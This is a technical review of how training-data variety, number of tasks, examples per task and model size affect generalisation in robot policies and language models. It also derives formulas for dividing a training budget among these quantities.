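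After training on a single task, the policy got worse at picking up unfamiliar objects. With up to 144 tasks, success rose by as much as 58 percentage points in new scenes with familiar objects, and 39 points with new objects. These gains depended on a critic, a second network that estimates how well each possible action will turn out. Training the policy on its own successful attempts worked much less well. The total number of attempts grew with the number of tasks, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from more varied tasks and how much from more attempts.

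A smaller experiment compared eight scenes of one object with eight objects in one scene each, so both versions had eight tasks and the same number of attempts. Training on varied scenes did better by 6.6 points in new scenes, while training on varied objects did better by 9.4 points on new objects. These figures are differences between the two training sets, not gains over the original policy.

Varying the objects worked better overall than varying the scenes. With the strongest training method, training on eight objects improved on the original policy in both tests, while training on even 16 scenes of one object hardly helped with new objects. Korniak and colleagues suggest that a new object often needs a different grip, whereas a new scene mostly looks different. The eight objects probably also appeared in different scenes, which would have given the policy some practice with both kinds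 of change.

Shi and colleagues found that scenes mattered more than skills. The two results are compatible, because Shi and colleagues changed the surroundings and objects in their tests but kept tasks the policy had practised. A developer who knows what will change for users can vary that most in the training data.

The gains did not extend to very different tasks. On LIBERO, a benchmark whose tasks differ in their goals and required movements, Korniak and colleagues trained on up to 64 tasks without improving performance on unseen ones. They tested only two of their methods there and left out the strongest. Still, the result suggests that the number of training tasks matters less when those tasks have little in common with the new ones.

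### One million robot arms

A policy may also have to control a robot it has never used. In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated about a million simulated arms with different joints, lengths and grippers. Only about one candidate in 250 could move without hitting itself and also reach typical objects, but checking each one takes little compute. They then trained a policy, also called OmniAct, on successful simulated attempts and tested it on new arms in new scenes.

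With about 800,000 arms in training, the policy completed 63.0% of the test tasks. Success fell to 56.5% with half as many arms and to 36.2% with an eighth as many. The collection has only about 1.3 recorded attempts per arm, so removing arms also removed nearly the same share of the data. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of more arms and more data.

Telling the policy how the arm is built also helped it control a real arm unlike most of those in training. OmniAct, which receives the position and direction of every joint, completed 13 of 20 trials on this arm. A comparison model trained on the same simulated attempts without this information failed all 20, although it did almost as well as OmniAct in simulation, at 57.9%.

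*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (Ai et al., 2025) found a similar trend for walking. Ai and colleagues generated about 1,000 robots with two, four or six legs. The more of these robots a single policy was trained on, the better it generalised to new ones.

Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found that a policy can adapt to a new robot after pretraining on only one. They compared pretraining on AgiBot World, which uses a single robot, with pretraining on Open X-Embodiment, which covers 22 kinds of robot, including the simulated arm used for testing. With 125 demonstrations per task on that arm, Open X-Embodiment led to slightly better results. The two were equal at 250, and AgiBot World was better with more. These policies were trained on demonstrations from the new robot, whereas OmniAct had to control its new robot without any. AgiBot World's demonstrations are also more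 consistent, which may have outweighed the lack of variety in robots.

*Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) reports that simply pooling datasets from different robots often makes a policy worse. It also reports that describing movements relative to the robot's gripper was critical for transfer between robots. For a developer with one kind of robot, consistent data from that robot is probably the safer choice.

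### Larger models and more demonstrations

Current robot models usually start from a vision-language model pretrained on images and text. A larger robot model therefore often has better pretraining as well as more parameters, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

In one of the clearer comparisons of model size, Xiaomi Robotics trained models of about 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters on the same 20,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers, then trained them further on robot data. On four household tasks that were in the training data, but in new places, the models succeeded 61%, 75% and 79% of the time.

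The same paper varied the hours of recordings used to train the middle model. Success was 26% with no recordings, 53% with an eighth of them, about 69% with half and 75% with all. The middle model did better with half the recordings than the smallest did with all of them, so for the smallest model with half the recordings, doubling the model's size raised success more than doubling the recordings. Moving from the middle model to the largest added four points, compared with about six from the middle model's last doubling of recordings. Xiaomi Robotics also found that increasing model size reduced errors in predicted movements less than adding data did, and concluded that data was the main limit.

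Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a company post from November 2025, reports that a one-billion-parameter model stopped improving on a withheld task early in pretraining, while models with six and seven billion parameters kept improving. This fits the finding that small language models lose more when they have many tasks to learn. However, Generalist AI measured error in predicting the next movement, and Lin and colleagues found that such errors often do not match a robot's real performance.

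A much larger model can sometimes make up for having fewer demonstrations. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected vision-language models of 2 billion to 552 billion parameters to action networks of the same design, and trained only the action networks and their connections. On one group of simulated tasks, the largest model succeeded 87.8% of the time with 10 demonstrations per task, while a 2-billion-parameter model succeeded 85.6% of the time with 50.

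On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, demonstrations mattered more:

| Parameters | 30 demonstrations per task | 100 demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 32 billion | 22–26% | 43–46% |
| 552 billion | 30.7% | 54.9% |

Here the smaller models with 100 demonstrations easily beat the largest one with 30. Size made little difference between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters. The 552-billion-parameter model uses only some of its parameters at a time and belongs to a different family from the others, so its advantage may come from better pretraining. It needed four graphics processors to run, while each smaller model needed one.

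The benefit of a larger policy can depend on which part is enlarged. In the water-pouring task, Lin and colleagues raised the score from 0.66 to 0.90 by enlarging the network that processes images. Enlarging the network that produces movements did not help, and its largest version scored 0.83. OmniAct, with 0.4 billion parameters, beat a model of about five billion on the unusual real arm, although the larger model had trained on that type of arm. For a policy that has to control unfamiliar robot bodies, the right inputs and training data can matter more than size.

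There is much less evidence on model size than on data. Lin and colleagues ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots, mainly to study data. Most of these studies compare only two or three model sizes, and none varies model size and the number of tasks together. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* reports that imitation learning follows the same kinds of power law as language modelling, including one for the best model size. But the constants in these laws depend heavily on details such as how the model encodes its inputs, so a developer cannot simply copy the ratio of parameters to data from another project.

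## How the structure of a task family sets the number of tasks needed

Training on up to 64 varied robot tasks did not help Korniak and colleagues' policy with unseen tasks, but in another task family, training on 122 tasks is enough to solve about 6,400 others. The number of training tasks therefore means little unless we know what the tasks have in common. If every task combines the same few parts, training on one also gives practice with parts of many others, but if the tasks have nothing in common, training on one does not help with the rest.

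For parity problems, the number of tasks needed can depend on whether the training data include intermediate steps. The input is a string of bits, and each task has its own hidden set of positions. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. With 15 bits and seven hidden positions, there are 6,435 tasks. A model trained only on final answers has to treat each task as a separate rule. If the training data also give the running answer after each hidden position, every task becomes a chain of seven steps, each of which only involves picking one of 15 positions.

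Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, tested both versions with transformers that learn a task from examples in the prompt. On a small family of 45 tasks, models trained on final answers did only slightly better than guessing on unseen tasks, however many tasks they had trained on, while those trained with the running answers generalised almost perfectly. In the family of 6,435 tasks, training on about 122 with running answers gave more than 95% accuracy on the rest.

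### Training tasks needed for a family of 100,000

Abedsoltan and colleagues explain this with a theorem about tasks made of T steps, with D possible operations at each step. Such a family contains D^T tasks. To learn it, a model needs to see each operation at each step at least once, and a single training task shows T of them. If the training tasks are random draws from the family, it is enough to have

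number of training tasks ≥ D × ln(100 × D × T).

With ten operations and five steps, the family has 10^5 = 100,000 tasks. The formula gives 10 × ln(5,000), or 86 training tasks, which is less than 0.1% of the family.

A random task has a 90% chance of not using a given operation at a given step, so the chance that none of the 86 tasks uses it there is 0.9^86, or about 1 in 8,600. There are 50 combinations of operation and step, so the chance that at least one combination is absent from all 86 tasks is at most 0.6%.

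The number of steps affects the number of tasks needed only through the logarithm. Doubling the steps to ten enlarges the family to ten billion tasks but raises the number needed only to 93. Doubling the operations to 20 instead gives only 3.2 million tasks but raises the number needed to 185. The regression threshold likewise grew with the number of coefficients, not the number of possible tasks.

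A model that knows the operations still has to work out which ones a new task uses. For this it needs

examples of the new task ≥ 2 × ln(100 × T × training tasks) / c²,

where c measures how much any two operations differ in their outputs, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For parity c is 1/2. With that value and 86 training tasks, the worked case needs 86 examples of the new task (the match is a coincidence). With both conditions met, the chance of getting the new task wrong is at most 2%.

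Without the running answers, each of the 6,435 parity tasks counts as a single operation. Instead of 139 random draws, the same formula then gives about 86,000, which is enough to include practically every task in the family.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that there are unlimited examples of each training task, that the training data include the output of every step, and that any two operations at a step give measurably different results. It shows that some learning procedure will succeed under these conditions, but not that ordinary transformer training will.

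Transformers came close to the predicted growth in two of three task families. On parity, the number of tasks needed hardly changed as the number of hidden positions rose from three to seven. On arithmetic where each step either adds or multiplies, a few hundred training tasks were enough for a family of more than 33 million.

The third family was translating a word through a chain of languages. The number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the length of the chain instead of its logarithm. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that small errors at each step accumulate, so longer chains require more accurate steps. Training on a few hundred tasks was still enough to generalise to about a million.

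A model can fail on unseen tasks even after training on most of the family, if the training tasks all lack a part that the unseen tasks need. In one test, with ten bits and three hidden positions, training excluded every task whose second hidden position was the fifth bit. The model trained on all the others, more than 80% of the family, but got only 45.6% right on the excluded tasks, which is no better than guessing. In a second test, training excluded every task that used both the fourth and sixth bits. Accuracy on those tasks was 96.2%, because the model had practised with each of the two bits in other tasks.

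A developer who can choose the tasks may therefore need fewer than one who samples them at random. In the worked case, ten tasks would cover every operation at every step if the first task used the first operation at all five steps, the second task used the second operation at all five, and so on. In the theory, these ten tasks are enough because the model sees the result of each step separately.

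### Connecting the parts

Such a set can fail when the model is given only the final result. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied families in which each task combines a few modules from a larger collection. Each module is a table of weights, and the weighted sum of the chosen modules defines a small network that turns inputs into outputs. A second network is given a description of the task and an input, and has to predict the small network's output.

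They found that training must include every module and also combine each group of modules with modules outside it. If a group appears only with its own members, several different versions of the modules fit the data equally well, so training cannot identify the right one. The ten hand-picked tasks above have this flaw because no task mixes two operations.

Generalisation also suffered when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were much more common than the rest. An uneven collection of tasks is therefore acceptable as long as each module appears often enough. Before adding more tasks, a developer can list the modules that users' tasks will need, then check how often each one appears in training and which others it appears with.

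### Colours, shapes and unseen combinations

Images also combine parts, such as a colour and a shape. Under the definition used here, an image with a new combination is a new example of a trained task, since the rules for naming colours and shapes stay the same. But the model faces a similar problem, because it has to recognise each part in a combination it hasn't seen before.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers to name two attributes of each picture, such as a digit and its colour. Each attribute had three values, and training included two of the three possible combinations for each value. Accuracy was close to 100% on trained combinations. On unseen ones it fell by between 27% and 95%, although in every dataset at least one attribute lost only 3% to 17%. The researchers had picked the best version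 of each model using the test images, which should have made the drops smaller.

When each value appeared in only one combination, training on four times as many images from the same combinations still left drops of 60% to 80%. This is probably because, if every red picture in training shows a 7, more red 7s cannot teach the model whether to use the colour or the digit.

Adding values for each attribute while keeping the dataset the same size improved accuracy on unseen combinations, and so did adding combinations of the same values. When training included less than a tenth of the combinations, accuracy on the rest was no better than chance. It reached 60% to 80% when training included between a quarter and three-quarters of them, and passed 90% on most datasets only when training included more than three-quarters.

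Pairs leave little room to reduce the number of training tasks, so these shares are much larger than 86 tasks out of 100,000. With ten operations and two steps, Abedsoltan and colleagues' formula gives about 76 random draws from a family of 100 tasks. The share needed is much smaller when tasks combine many parts.

In one case, two combinations per value are enough. Uselis and colleagues proved this for models whose internal representation of an image is a sum, with one set of numbers for the colour and another for the shape. The representation of a red circle is then

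red square + blue circle − blue square,

so a model can work it out without having seen one. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations would be enough to recognise the other 80. The proof also requires the sets of numbers for different values to be independent of one another, which becomes harder to satisfy as the number of values grows.

Such a representation is hard to get. Models trained from scratch showed it clearly only after training on more than three-quarters of the combinations, which left few unseen combinations to generalise to. Large pretrained image models have it in part. With two combinations per value, the best of them named some attributes with more than 90% accuracy but did worse on others. A developer who starts from a pretrained model may therefore need fewer combinations than these percentages suggest, but should test each attribute separately.

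### When scale helps a model combine parts

Training on more tasks and using a larger model can be enough for an ordinary network to achieve this kind of generalisation. In the module families of Redhardt and colleagues, the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. With enough training tasks, larger models consistently did better on unseen tasks, even though they could memorise more. Results were similar in a second family, where each task was to find the best behaviour in a grid world with combined goals.

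A network can provably represent the general solution with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, while memorising every task needs capacity that grows with the number of combinations of modules. The general solution is therefore much simpler in a large family, which may be why training finds it, although the proof does not guarantee that it will.

Other experiments have found almost no generalisation of this kind. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to transform coloured shapes on a grid, for example by rotating a shape and then moving it up. Each experiment used three transformations. The networks trained on nearly all the two-step combinations of these and were tested on one that had been left out. The best network solved about 80% of new examples of the trained combinations but only 0.1% of examples of the missing one. More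 examples, longer training and larger models did not help. The network often applied a combination it had trained on instead of the one in the instruction.

The training data included every transformation, so missing parts cannot explain this failure. The number of parts probably matters. Three transformations have at most nine two-step combinations, which a network can easily memorise one by one, whereas Redhardt and colleagues used 8 to 32 modules and up to millions of tasks. An effect of the number of parts would also fit the image results, where adding values helped even when the dataset stayed the same size.

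*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) trained a robot on commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always using a third of the possible combinations. The robot succeeded on 85.1% of the commands it had not learned when there were 180 combinations, but only 29% when there were 48. The larger vocabulary also meant more training commands (60 instead of 16), so the experiment cannot separate the effect of vocabulary size from the effect of the number of training commands.

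The way the parts combine may also matter. Redhardt and colleagues added modules together, while in the grid experiments each transformation was applied to the result of the previous one. Networks trained only on final grids have to infer the intermediate one. No experiment has varied the number of parts separately from the way they combine, so it's unclear which matters more.

A developer can also build the structure into the network. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calculates that an ordinary network needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of independent ways its input can vary. A network divided into modules that match the structure of the task avoids this growth. Because the modules often fail to line up with the parts of the task, the paper also introduces a training rule to align them.

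### Two-step programs in language models

In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) tested whether pretrained language models can learn to combine operations during later training. The model receives three pairs of input and output grids and must write a program that turns each input into its output, using a specialised language of 119 operations. Each program is a task under the definition used here. Before this training, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could not write any such programs.

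They trained it on 450 one-step programs and up to 250 two-step ones, then gave it 64 attempts at each of 500 new two-step problems. With no two-step programs in training, it solved none of the problems. With 250, it solved 33.6%. They repeated the experiment with a smaller and a larger model, running each once:

| Parameters | Solved after 100 two-step programs | Solved after 250 two-step programs |
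|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 17.0% | 29.6% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 33.6% |
| 32 billion | 25.4% | 36.6% |

The smallest model with 250 training programs did better than the largest with 100. In this setting, adding 150 programs helped more than using eight times as many parameters, and it took far less compute.

Two-step programs helped only if no single step could do the same thing. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally, for example, is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. When all 100 two-step programs had one-step equivalents, the model solved less than 1% of the test problems. This shows that the gain did not come simply from having more data.

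The example grids also had to rule out shortcuts. If every grid in the prompt is symmetrical, a program that flips and recolours it gives the same output as one that only recolours it. With real two-step programs, success was 18.3% when the grids were chosen carefully and 6.9% when they were chosen carelessly. Mixing in programs with shortcuts reduced success gradually, so a few bad examples waste some of the training budget but don't make the other examples useless.

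Reinforcement learning could not make up for missing two-step programs. After training on one-step programs alone, the model failed all 512 attempts at each of the 500 problems, which left no successes to reinforce. When the model had first learned from 100 two-step programs, reinforcement learning raised success within 64 attempts by about two percentage points, but the advantage disappeared with 512 attempts. Other studies have found that reinforcement learning does teach models to combine skills, but Ma and Anand suggest that pretraining had already covered the skills in those cases.

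The effect was smaller in ordinary language. Training on 500 questions that require facts from two passages gave a score of 0.791 on questions of that kind, compared with 0.752 after training on similar-looking questions whose answer was in one passage.

### Benchmarks that a model can pass without combining anything

The same kind of shortcut can make a model look better at unseen tasks than it is. Sorting a word's letters and then picking the most common one gives the same result as doing those steps in reverse order. If one order is in the training data and the other is in the test, the model can succeed by recalling the overall effect.

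*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps when test tasks have similar effects to training tasks, using sequences of six simple operations on strings. Models trained only on final answers got 70% right when every test sequence had the same or partly the same effect as a training sequence, and 4% when none did. With a second set of operations, where every sequence had a different effect, they got none right.

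Removing only near-identical sequences was not enough to ensure that the test sequences were new. When the researchers counted two sequences as equivalent only if their outputs matched at least 95% of the time, accuracy on supposedly new sequences was 84%. A developer who withholds tasks by name or by list of steps could therefore conclude that a modest number of training tasks is enough, even though many of the test tasks are not really new.

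Models trained to write out each intermediate result were nearly perfect on new sequences of the length they were trained on, even without such partners, which agrees with the parity results. When a task has recognisable steps, adding those steps to existing training examples may therefore improve performance on unseen combinations more than adding new tasks would.

Pretrained models can benefit from the same overlap. Pruthi and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. With the number of training examples fixed, accuracy rose substantially when the training set included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, but only slightly when it did not.

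### Features that favour each purchase

When the tasks in a family reuse a small number of parts, it is better to put more of the budget into adding tasks, chosen so that every part appears in varied combinations with others. The number of tasks needed depends mainly on the number of parts, so further tasks should help less once training covers the parts well. A larger model is then a more promising use of the budget, as in the module families. If the tasks share almost nothing, adding tasks does little for performance on unseen ones, and the budget is better spent on examples of the tasks that users need.

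Harder tasks take more examples to learn. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained networks on one grid transformation at a time. With 1,000 examples, a transformer adapted to grids learned to move shapes perfectly but never rotated them correctly. With 10,000, it got 96.6% of rotations right. A standard transformer needed ten times as many examples for each transformation. Giving every task the same number of examples would therefore waste some of the budget, because only the hard tasks need the extra data. The right division also depends on which tasks users care about.

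**Noise.** Noisy outputs favour more examples of each task. For a limited number of examples, Abedsoltan and colleagues derived a bound that gives

examples per training task ≈ 2 × ln(100 × T × training tasks × candidates) / r².

Here "candidates" is the number of operations the model selects from at each step, and r is the smallest difference between the right operation and a wrong one, on the same scale as c. In the worked case with 1,000 candidates and r = 0.5, each of the 86 tasks needs about 141 examples, or about 12,000 in total. If each step outputs one bit, randomly flipping a quarter of the outputs halves r. Each task then needs about 563 examples, or about 48,000 in total, while the number of training tasks stays at 86.

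Adding training tasks that arrange familiar parts in the same way is a poor use of the budget if users' tasks arrange them differently. Pruthi and colleagues found that accuracy fell steadily as the positions of operations in the test sequences moved away from those in training, even for models that wrote out their steps. Models can also fail on tasks longer than those in training. After training on 250 two-step programs, Ma and Anand's model solved only 2.2% of three-step problems. Adding 250 three-step programs to a mixture with 100 two-step ones helped with three-step problems, but success on four-step problems rose only from 0.9% to 2.3%. A developer who expects users to need longer tasks should therefore include tasks of that length in training, even if they cost more to build.

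## Calculating a split from scaling exponents and prices

A developer who knows how fast loss falls with model size, examples per task and number of tasks, and what each one costs, can calculate the best split. The calculation is short if the loss is a sum of power laws, one for each quantity. The answer depends on whether the costs add up or multiply.

### When costs add

Suppose a developer pays for environments and tasks separately, so that the total cost is the price of each times the quantity, added together.

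If a quantity's exponent is 0.4, raising the quantity by 1% lowers its part of the loss by about 0.4%. The extra 1% costs 1% of what the developer already spends on that quantity. At the best split, the last dollar spent on each quantity must lower the loss by the same amount, because otherwise moving a dollar from one to another would help. It follows that

spending on a quantity ∝ its exponent × the loss it still contributes.

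For example, if environments still contribute 0.30 to the loss with an exponent of 0.4, and tasks contribute 0.20 with an exponent of 0.3, the products are 0.12 and 0.06, so environments should get two-thirds of the money.

A higher price per unit is a reason to buy fewer units, but not necessarily to spend less in total. Suppose two quantities have the same constant and the same exponent, 0.26, but one costs 23 times as much per unit. The best plan buys about one-twelfth as many units of the expensive one and spends about twice as much on it as on the other.

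As the budget grows, the quantity with the smaller exponent should grow faster, because its loss term falls more slowly and makes up a growing share of the remaining loss. In the formula, the logarithm of each quantity's growth factor is proportional to 1/(1 + exponent). When a quantity with an exponent of 0.4 grows tenfold, one with an exponent of 0.1 should grow about nineteenfold.

### When quantities multiply into the cost

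Labels work differently, because the total is the number of tasks (T) times the examples per task (m). Raising either by 1% adds 1% to the whole bill, so at the best split

exponent of T × loss from too few tasks = exponent of m × loss from too few examples.

Take the invented law

loss = T^(−0.5) + m^(−0.25), with T × m = B.

The rule gives m = T²/16. With B = 4,000 labels, the best split is 40 tasks with 100 examples each, and the loss is 0.474. With B = 4,000,000, it is 400 tasks with 10,000 examples each, and the loss is 0.150. When the budget grows by a factor of 1,000, the number of tasks should therefore grow by a factor of 10 and the number of examples per task by a factor of 100. The number of tasks should grow more slowly because it has the larger exponent, so a small increase is enough to reduce its part of the loss.

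The table compares four ways to use the larger budget, starting from 40 tasks with 100 examples each.

| What grows | Tasks | Examples per task | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples per task only | 40 | 100,000 | 0.214 |
| Both, following the rule | 400 | 10,000 | 0.150 |
| Both, by the same factor | 1,265 | 3,162 | 0.161 |
| Tasks only | 40,000 | 100 | 0.321 |

In general, T grows as B raised to the power (exponent of m)/(sum of the exponents), and m as B raised to the power (exponent of T)/(sum of the exponents). If the exponents are equal, both grow as the square root of the budget, as in the rule that fitted the ImageNet experiments. The law used earlier for the team with 100,000 labels had the exponents the other way round, 0.25 for tasks and 0.5 for examples. With 100,000 labels, its best split is about 855 tasks with 117 examples each. With a million labels, it is about 3,970 tasks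 with 252 examples each, so the number of tasks grows faster than the number of examples per task.

Even with the best split, loss falls more slowly with the total budget than with either quantity alone. The exponent for the total budget is the product of the two exponents divided by their sum. In the worked example this is 1/6, so halving the loss takes 64 times the budget.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for how much a poor split raises the loss. In the worked example, the formula gives a loss 3% above the best if the developer uses twice the best number of tasks and half the examples of each, and 29% above the best with ten times the best number of tasks. Loss falls so slowly as the budget grows that the first error is equivalent to wasting 15% of the budget and the second to wasting 78%.

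### Model size and training tokens

Compute-optimal training of language models is the same problem. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so the best split makes exponent × remaining loss equal for parameters and tokens. If the exponents are similar, parameters and tokens should both grow roughly as the square root of compute, which keeps the number of tokens per parameter about constant. In the Chinchilla study, this ratio is about 20.

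Different fits can lead to very different splits. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, compare the equal-exponent fit with an earlier one by Kaplan and colleagues from 2020, in which the best model size grew as compute^0.73 and the number of tokens as compute^0.27. With a hundred times as much compute, the earlier fit gives 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens, whereas equal exponents give ten times as many of each. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on only about 1.7 tokens per parameter.

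The assumption that the two terms simply add can also be wrong. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted scaling laws to two sets of training runs, with 404 and 134 combinations of model size and data. The additive law was accurate near the middle of each set but made larger errors for small models with a lot of data and large models with little. They got better predictions by raising the sum to a power:

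loss = floor + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and A, B, α, β and k are constants fitted to the runs.

The outer power k doesn't change the formula for the best split, because the split that minimises the sum also minimises any positive power of it. But k does change the fitted values of the other constants. Videau and colleagues calculate that the two laws' recommended numbers of tokens per parameter differ by up to a hundredfold at the compute used for the largest models.

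They also tested whether low-compute sweeps can predict larger runs. They varied the data only for the smallest models and model size only with the least data, then predicted the loss of three much larger runs. On their own set, the additive law's average error was about 15%, compared with about 1% for the law with the outer power. Calculating a split from separate sweeps of tasks and examples could produce a similar error, so the formula is worth checking against a few runs with many tasks and many examples per task.

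### When extra examples stop helping

In the worked example, most of a larger budget is allocated to examples per task, on the assumption that more examples keep helping, but often they don't. Instruction tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions stopped improving at 64 examples per task, and the robot policies for pouring and mouse placement levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per location.

If examples beyond the first 100 per task did not help in the worked example, the loss from too few examples would stay at 0.316 however many more the developer bought. With 4,000,000 labels, 400 tasks with 10,000 examples each would give a loss of 0.366, while 40,000 tasks with 100 examples each would give 0.321. The advice would therefore reverse, and every additional label should go to a new task. Cioba and colleagues' constant optimum implies the same policy.

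A pilot that never went beyond 100 examples per task would not reveal this problem. Its results would lie exactly on a power law with an exponent of 0.25, and the developer would scale up in the wrong direction. Including one run with several times more examples per task than the rest of the pilot guards against this and takes little compute. The formula also fails for a model that is still memorising its training tasks, because extra examples can then raise the loss on unseen tasks.

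### Prices and discounts for agent training data

He et al. reported prices alongside their scaling exponents for agents. When they generated training data with a language model, an environment cost $4.10, a task $0.18 and a rollout $0.02.

Generated data is usually worth less than real data, so they estimated a discount for each kind:

equivalent real data = real data + discount factor × generated data.

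With equal amounts of real and generated data, the factor was 0.71 for the best method of generating environments, 0.54 for the method used for tasks and 0.34 for the method used for rollouts. A hundred real environments and a hundred generated ones are therefore worth about 171 real ones. Dividing each price by its factor gives the cost of the equivalent of one real item, which is $5.77 for an environment, $0.33 for a task and about $0.06 for a rollout.

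Too much generated data can make the agent worse. Success fell 5% below the level reached with real data alone when there were about 9.4 generated environments, 3.4 generated tasks or 1.4 generated rollouts for each real one. He et al. suggest that the ratio is highest for environments because they are programs, so an interpreter checks them at every step, whereas generated rollouts repeat the model's own habits. The factors above apply to an equal mixture, so a developer who relies almost entirely on generated data should expect a larger discount.

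These prices are far below what companies pay for environments that people build. The $20,000 website replica that Barber and Denain describe costs nearly 5,000 times as much as one of these generated environments. He et al. calculate that buying new worlds is the best use of money only if each costs less than about $40, and they expect a code repository with working tests to cost more than that.

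### Three plans at the same budget

To see whether the split matters, He and colleagues compared three plans for training agents on maths problems, with budgets from 1 to 32 times that of one standard training run of a four-billion-parameter model. One plan used the split calculated from their exponents and prices. Another copied compute-optimal pretraining, increasing model size and total data each as the square root of the budget and dividing the data equally among environments, tasks and rollouts. The third spent nearly the whole budget on rollouts.

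At budgets of up to 4 units, the three plans gave success rates within about one percentage point of each other. At 32 units, the recipe reached 51.3%, the pretraining rule 47.3% and the rollout-heavy plan 42.9%. Almost any sensible split therefore works about equally well on a small budget, but a poor choice lowers the success rate more as the budget grows. The recipe is estimated to need only about 60% of the compute to match the rollout-heavy plan.

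Two other runs used equal tokens and compute but split the budget differently, and their success rates differed by 14 points. They also differed in how often the agent received a reward, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

### Errors in the published recipe

In the comparison, one allocation did better than two others, but the derivation behind it is flawed. In the recipe, the number of environments grows as budget^0.34, tasks as budget^0.27, model size as budget^0.26 and rollouts per task–environment pair as budget^0.13. He and colleagues assume that costs add, and under their own solution each quantity's budget exponent is proportional to 1/(1 + its scaling exponent). Rollouts have the smallest scaling exponent (0.11) and should therefore grow fastest, while environments have the largest (0.41) and should grow slowest, but the recipe reverses this order.

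The recipe also leaves part of the budget unspent. When the budget grows 32-fold, the fastest-growing quantity in the recipe grows only 3.2-fold. If the total cost is the sum of the costs of each quantity, total spending cannot grow more than 3.2-fold.

Solving the problem with their published constants gives growth powers of about 0.95 for environments, 1.03 for model size, 1.06 for tasks and 1.21 for rollouts. The table compares the solution at 32 units with the allocation they trained.

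| Quantity | Solution at 32 units | Share of budget | Allocation they trained | Its cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | About 390 | 51% | 500 | 21.1 |
| Tasks | About 1,500 | 9% | 9,800 | 18.1 |
| Rollouts per pair | About 340 | 9% | 30 | 0.3 |
| Model size | About 66 billion | 31% | 14 billion | 2.1 |

At the published prices, the allocation that He and colleagues trained costs 41.6 units, which is 30% over the budget. This casts some doubt on whether the three plans cost the same. They report that their law predicted 51.7% success for this allocation, close to the measured 51.3%. But with the published constants the law gives only about 35%, so the reported agreement can't count as evidence for those constants.

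The solution in the table is also unsuitable as a plan. Its 340 rollouts and 66 billion parameters are far outside the ranges in which He and colleagues measured the exponents (up to 48 rollouts and 32 billion parameters). The number of rollouts is also so large because the cost formula is unrealistic. In it, an extra rollout per pair adds the same cost however many pairs there are. A standard run uses 8 rollouts per pair, so 340 would mean about 42 times as many attempts, but they add only about 3 units to the cost in the formula. If the formula multiplied rollouts by pairs, the solution would have far fewer rollouts.

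Environments get the largest share of spending in both the solution and the allocation used in training. But even in the solution, that share falls from 61% at a budget of 1 unit to 51% at 32 units, so the case for spending on environments weakens as the budget grows.

### Comparing the next purchase directly

A developer can avoid exponents by measuring the gain from the next purchase. Calibration runs by He et al. provide such measurements, with a standard setting of 256 environments, 10,240 tasks and 8 rollouts per pair. The table combines their measured gains with their prices before discounts, and assumes 256,000 pairs per run.

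| Change | Extra cost | Gain in success |
|---|---|---|
| 256 to 512 environments | $1,050 | 0.3 points |
| 10,240 to 20,480 tasks | $1,840 | 0.3 points |
| 8 to 16 rollouts per pair | $41,000 | 0.4 points |

Gains this small could be noise, so we can't tell from the table whether adding environments or adding tasks is better. But doubling the rollouts costs more than twenty times as much as doubling the environments or the tasks, for about the same gain. This comparison doesn't rely on the fitted curves, and it supports He and colleagues' main practical advice, which is to add rollouts last.

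### New prompts or more rollouts

Many costs are a mixture of the two cases above. A task often costs something to set up before its first example, so that

total cost = T × (set-up cost + price per example × m).

When each task has a set-up cost, a 1% increase in T still adds 1% to the whole bill, but a 1% increase in m adds 1% only to the part spent on examples. Set-up costs therefore favour fewer tasks with more examples each. In the worked example, where examples cost $1 each and set-up is free, $2 million is best spent on about 317 tasks with 6,300 examples each. If each task also costs $10,000 to set up, the best split is 100 tasks with 10,000 examples each.

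In reinforcement learning, reading a prompt is a set-up cost that all its rollouts share. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derived a bound on the error from sampling a limited number of prompts and rollouts. With n prompts and K rollouts of each, it is proportional to

1/√n + 1/√(nK).

More rollouts shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both. If every rollout costs the same and prompts are free, the best choice is therefore one rollout per prompt. If each new prompt has a cost of its own, the best number is

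K = (cost of a new prompt / cost of a rollout)^(2/3),

but never less than one. When a prompt costs eight times as much as a rollout, the formula gives four rollouts. The same mathematics applies if the cost of a new prompt includes writing the task and its grader. At 1,000 times the cost of a rollout, the formula gives 100.

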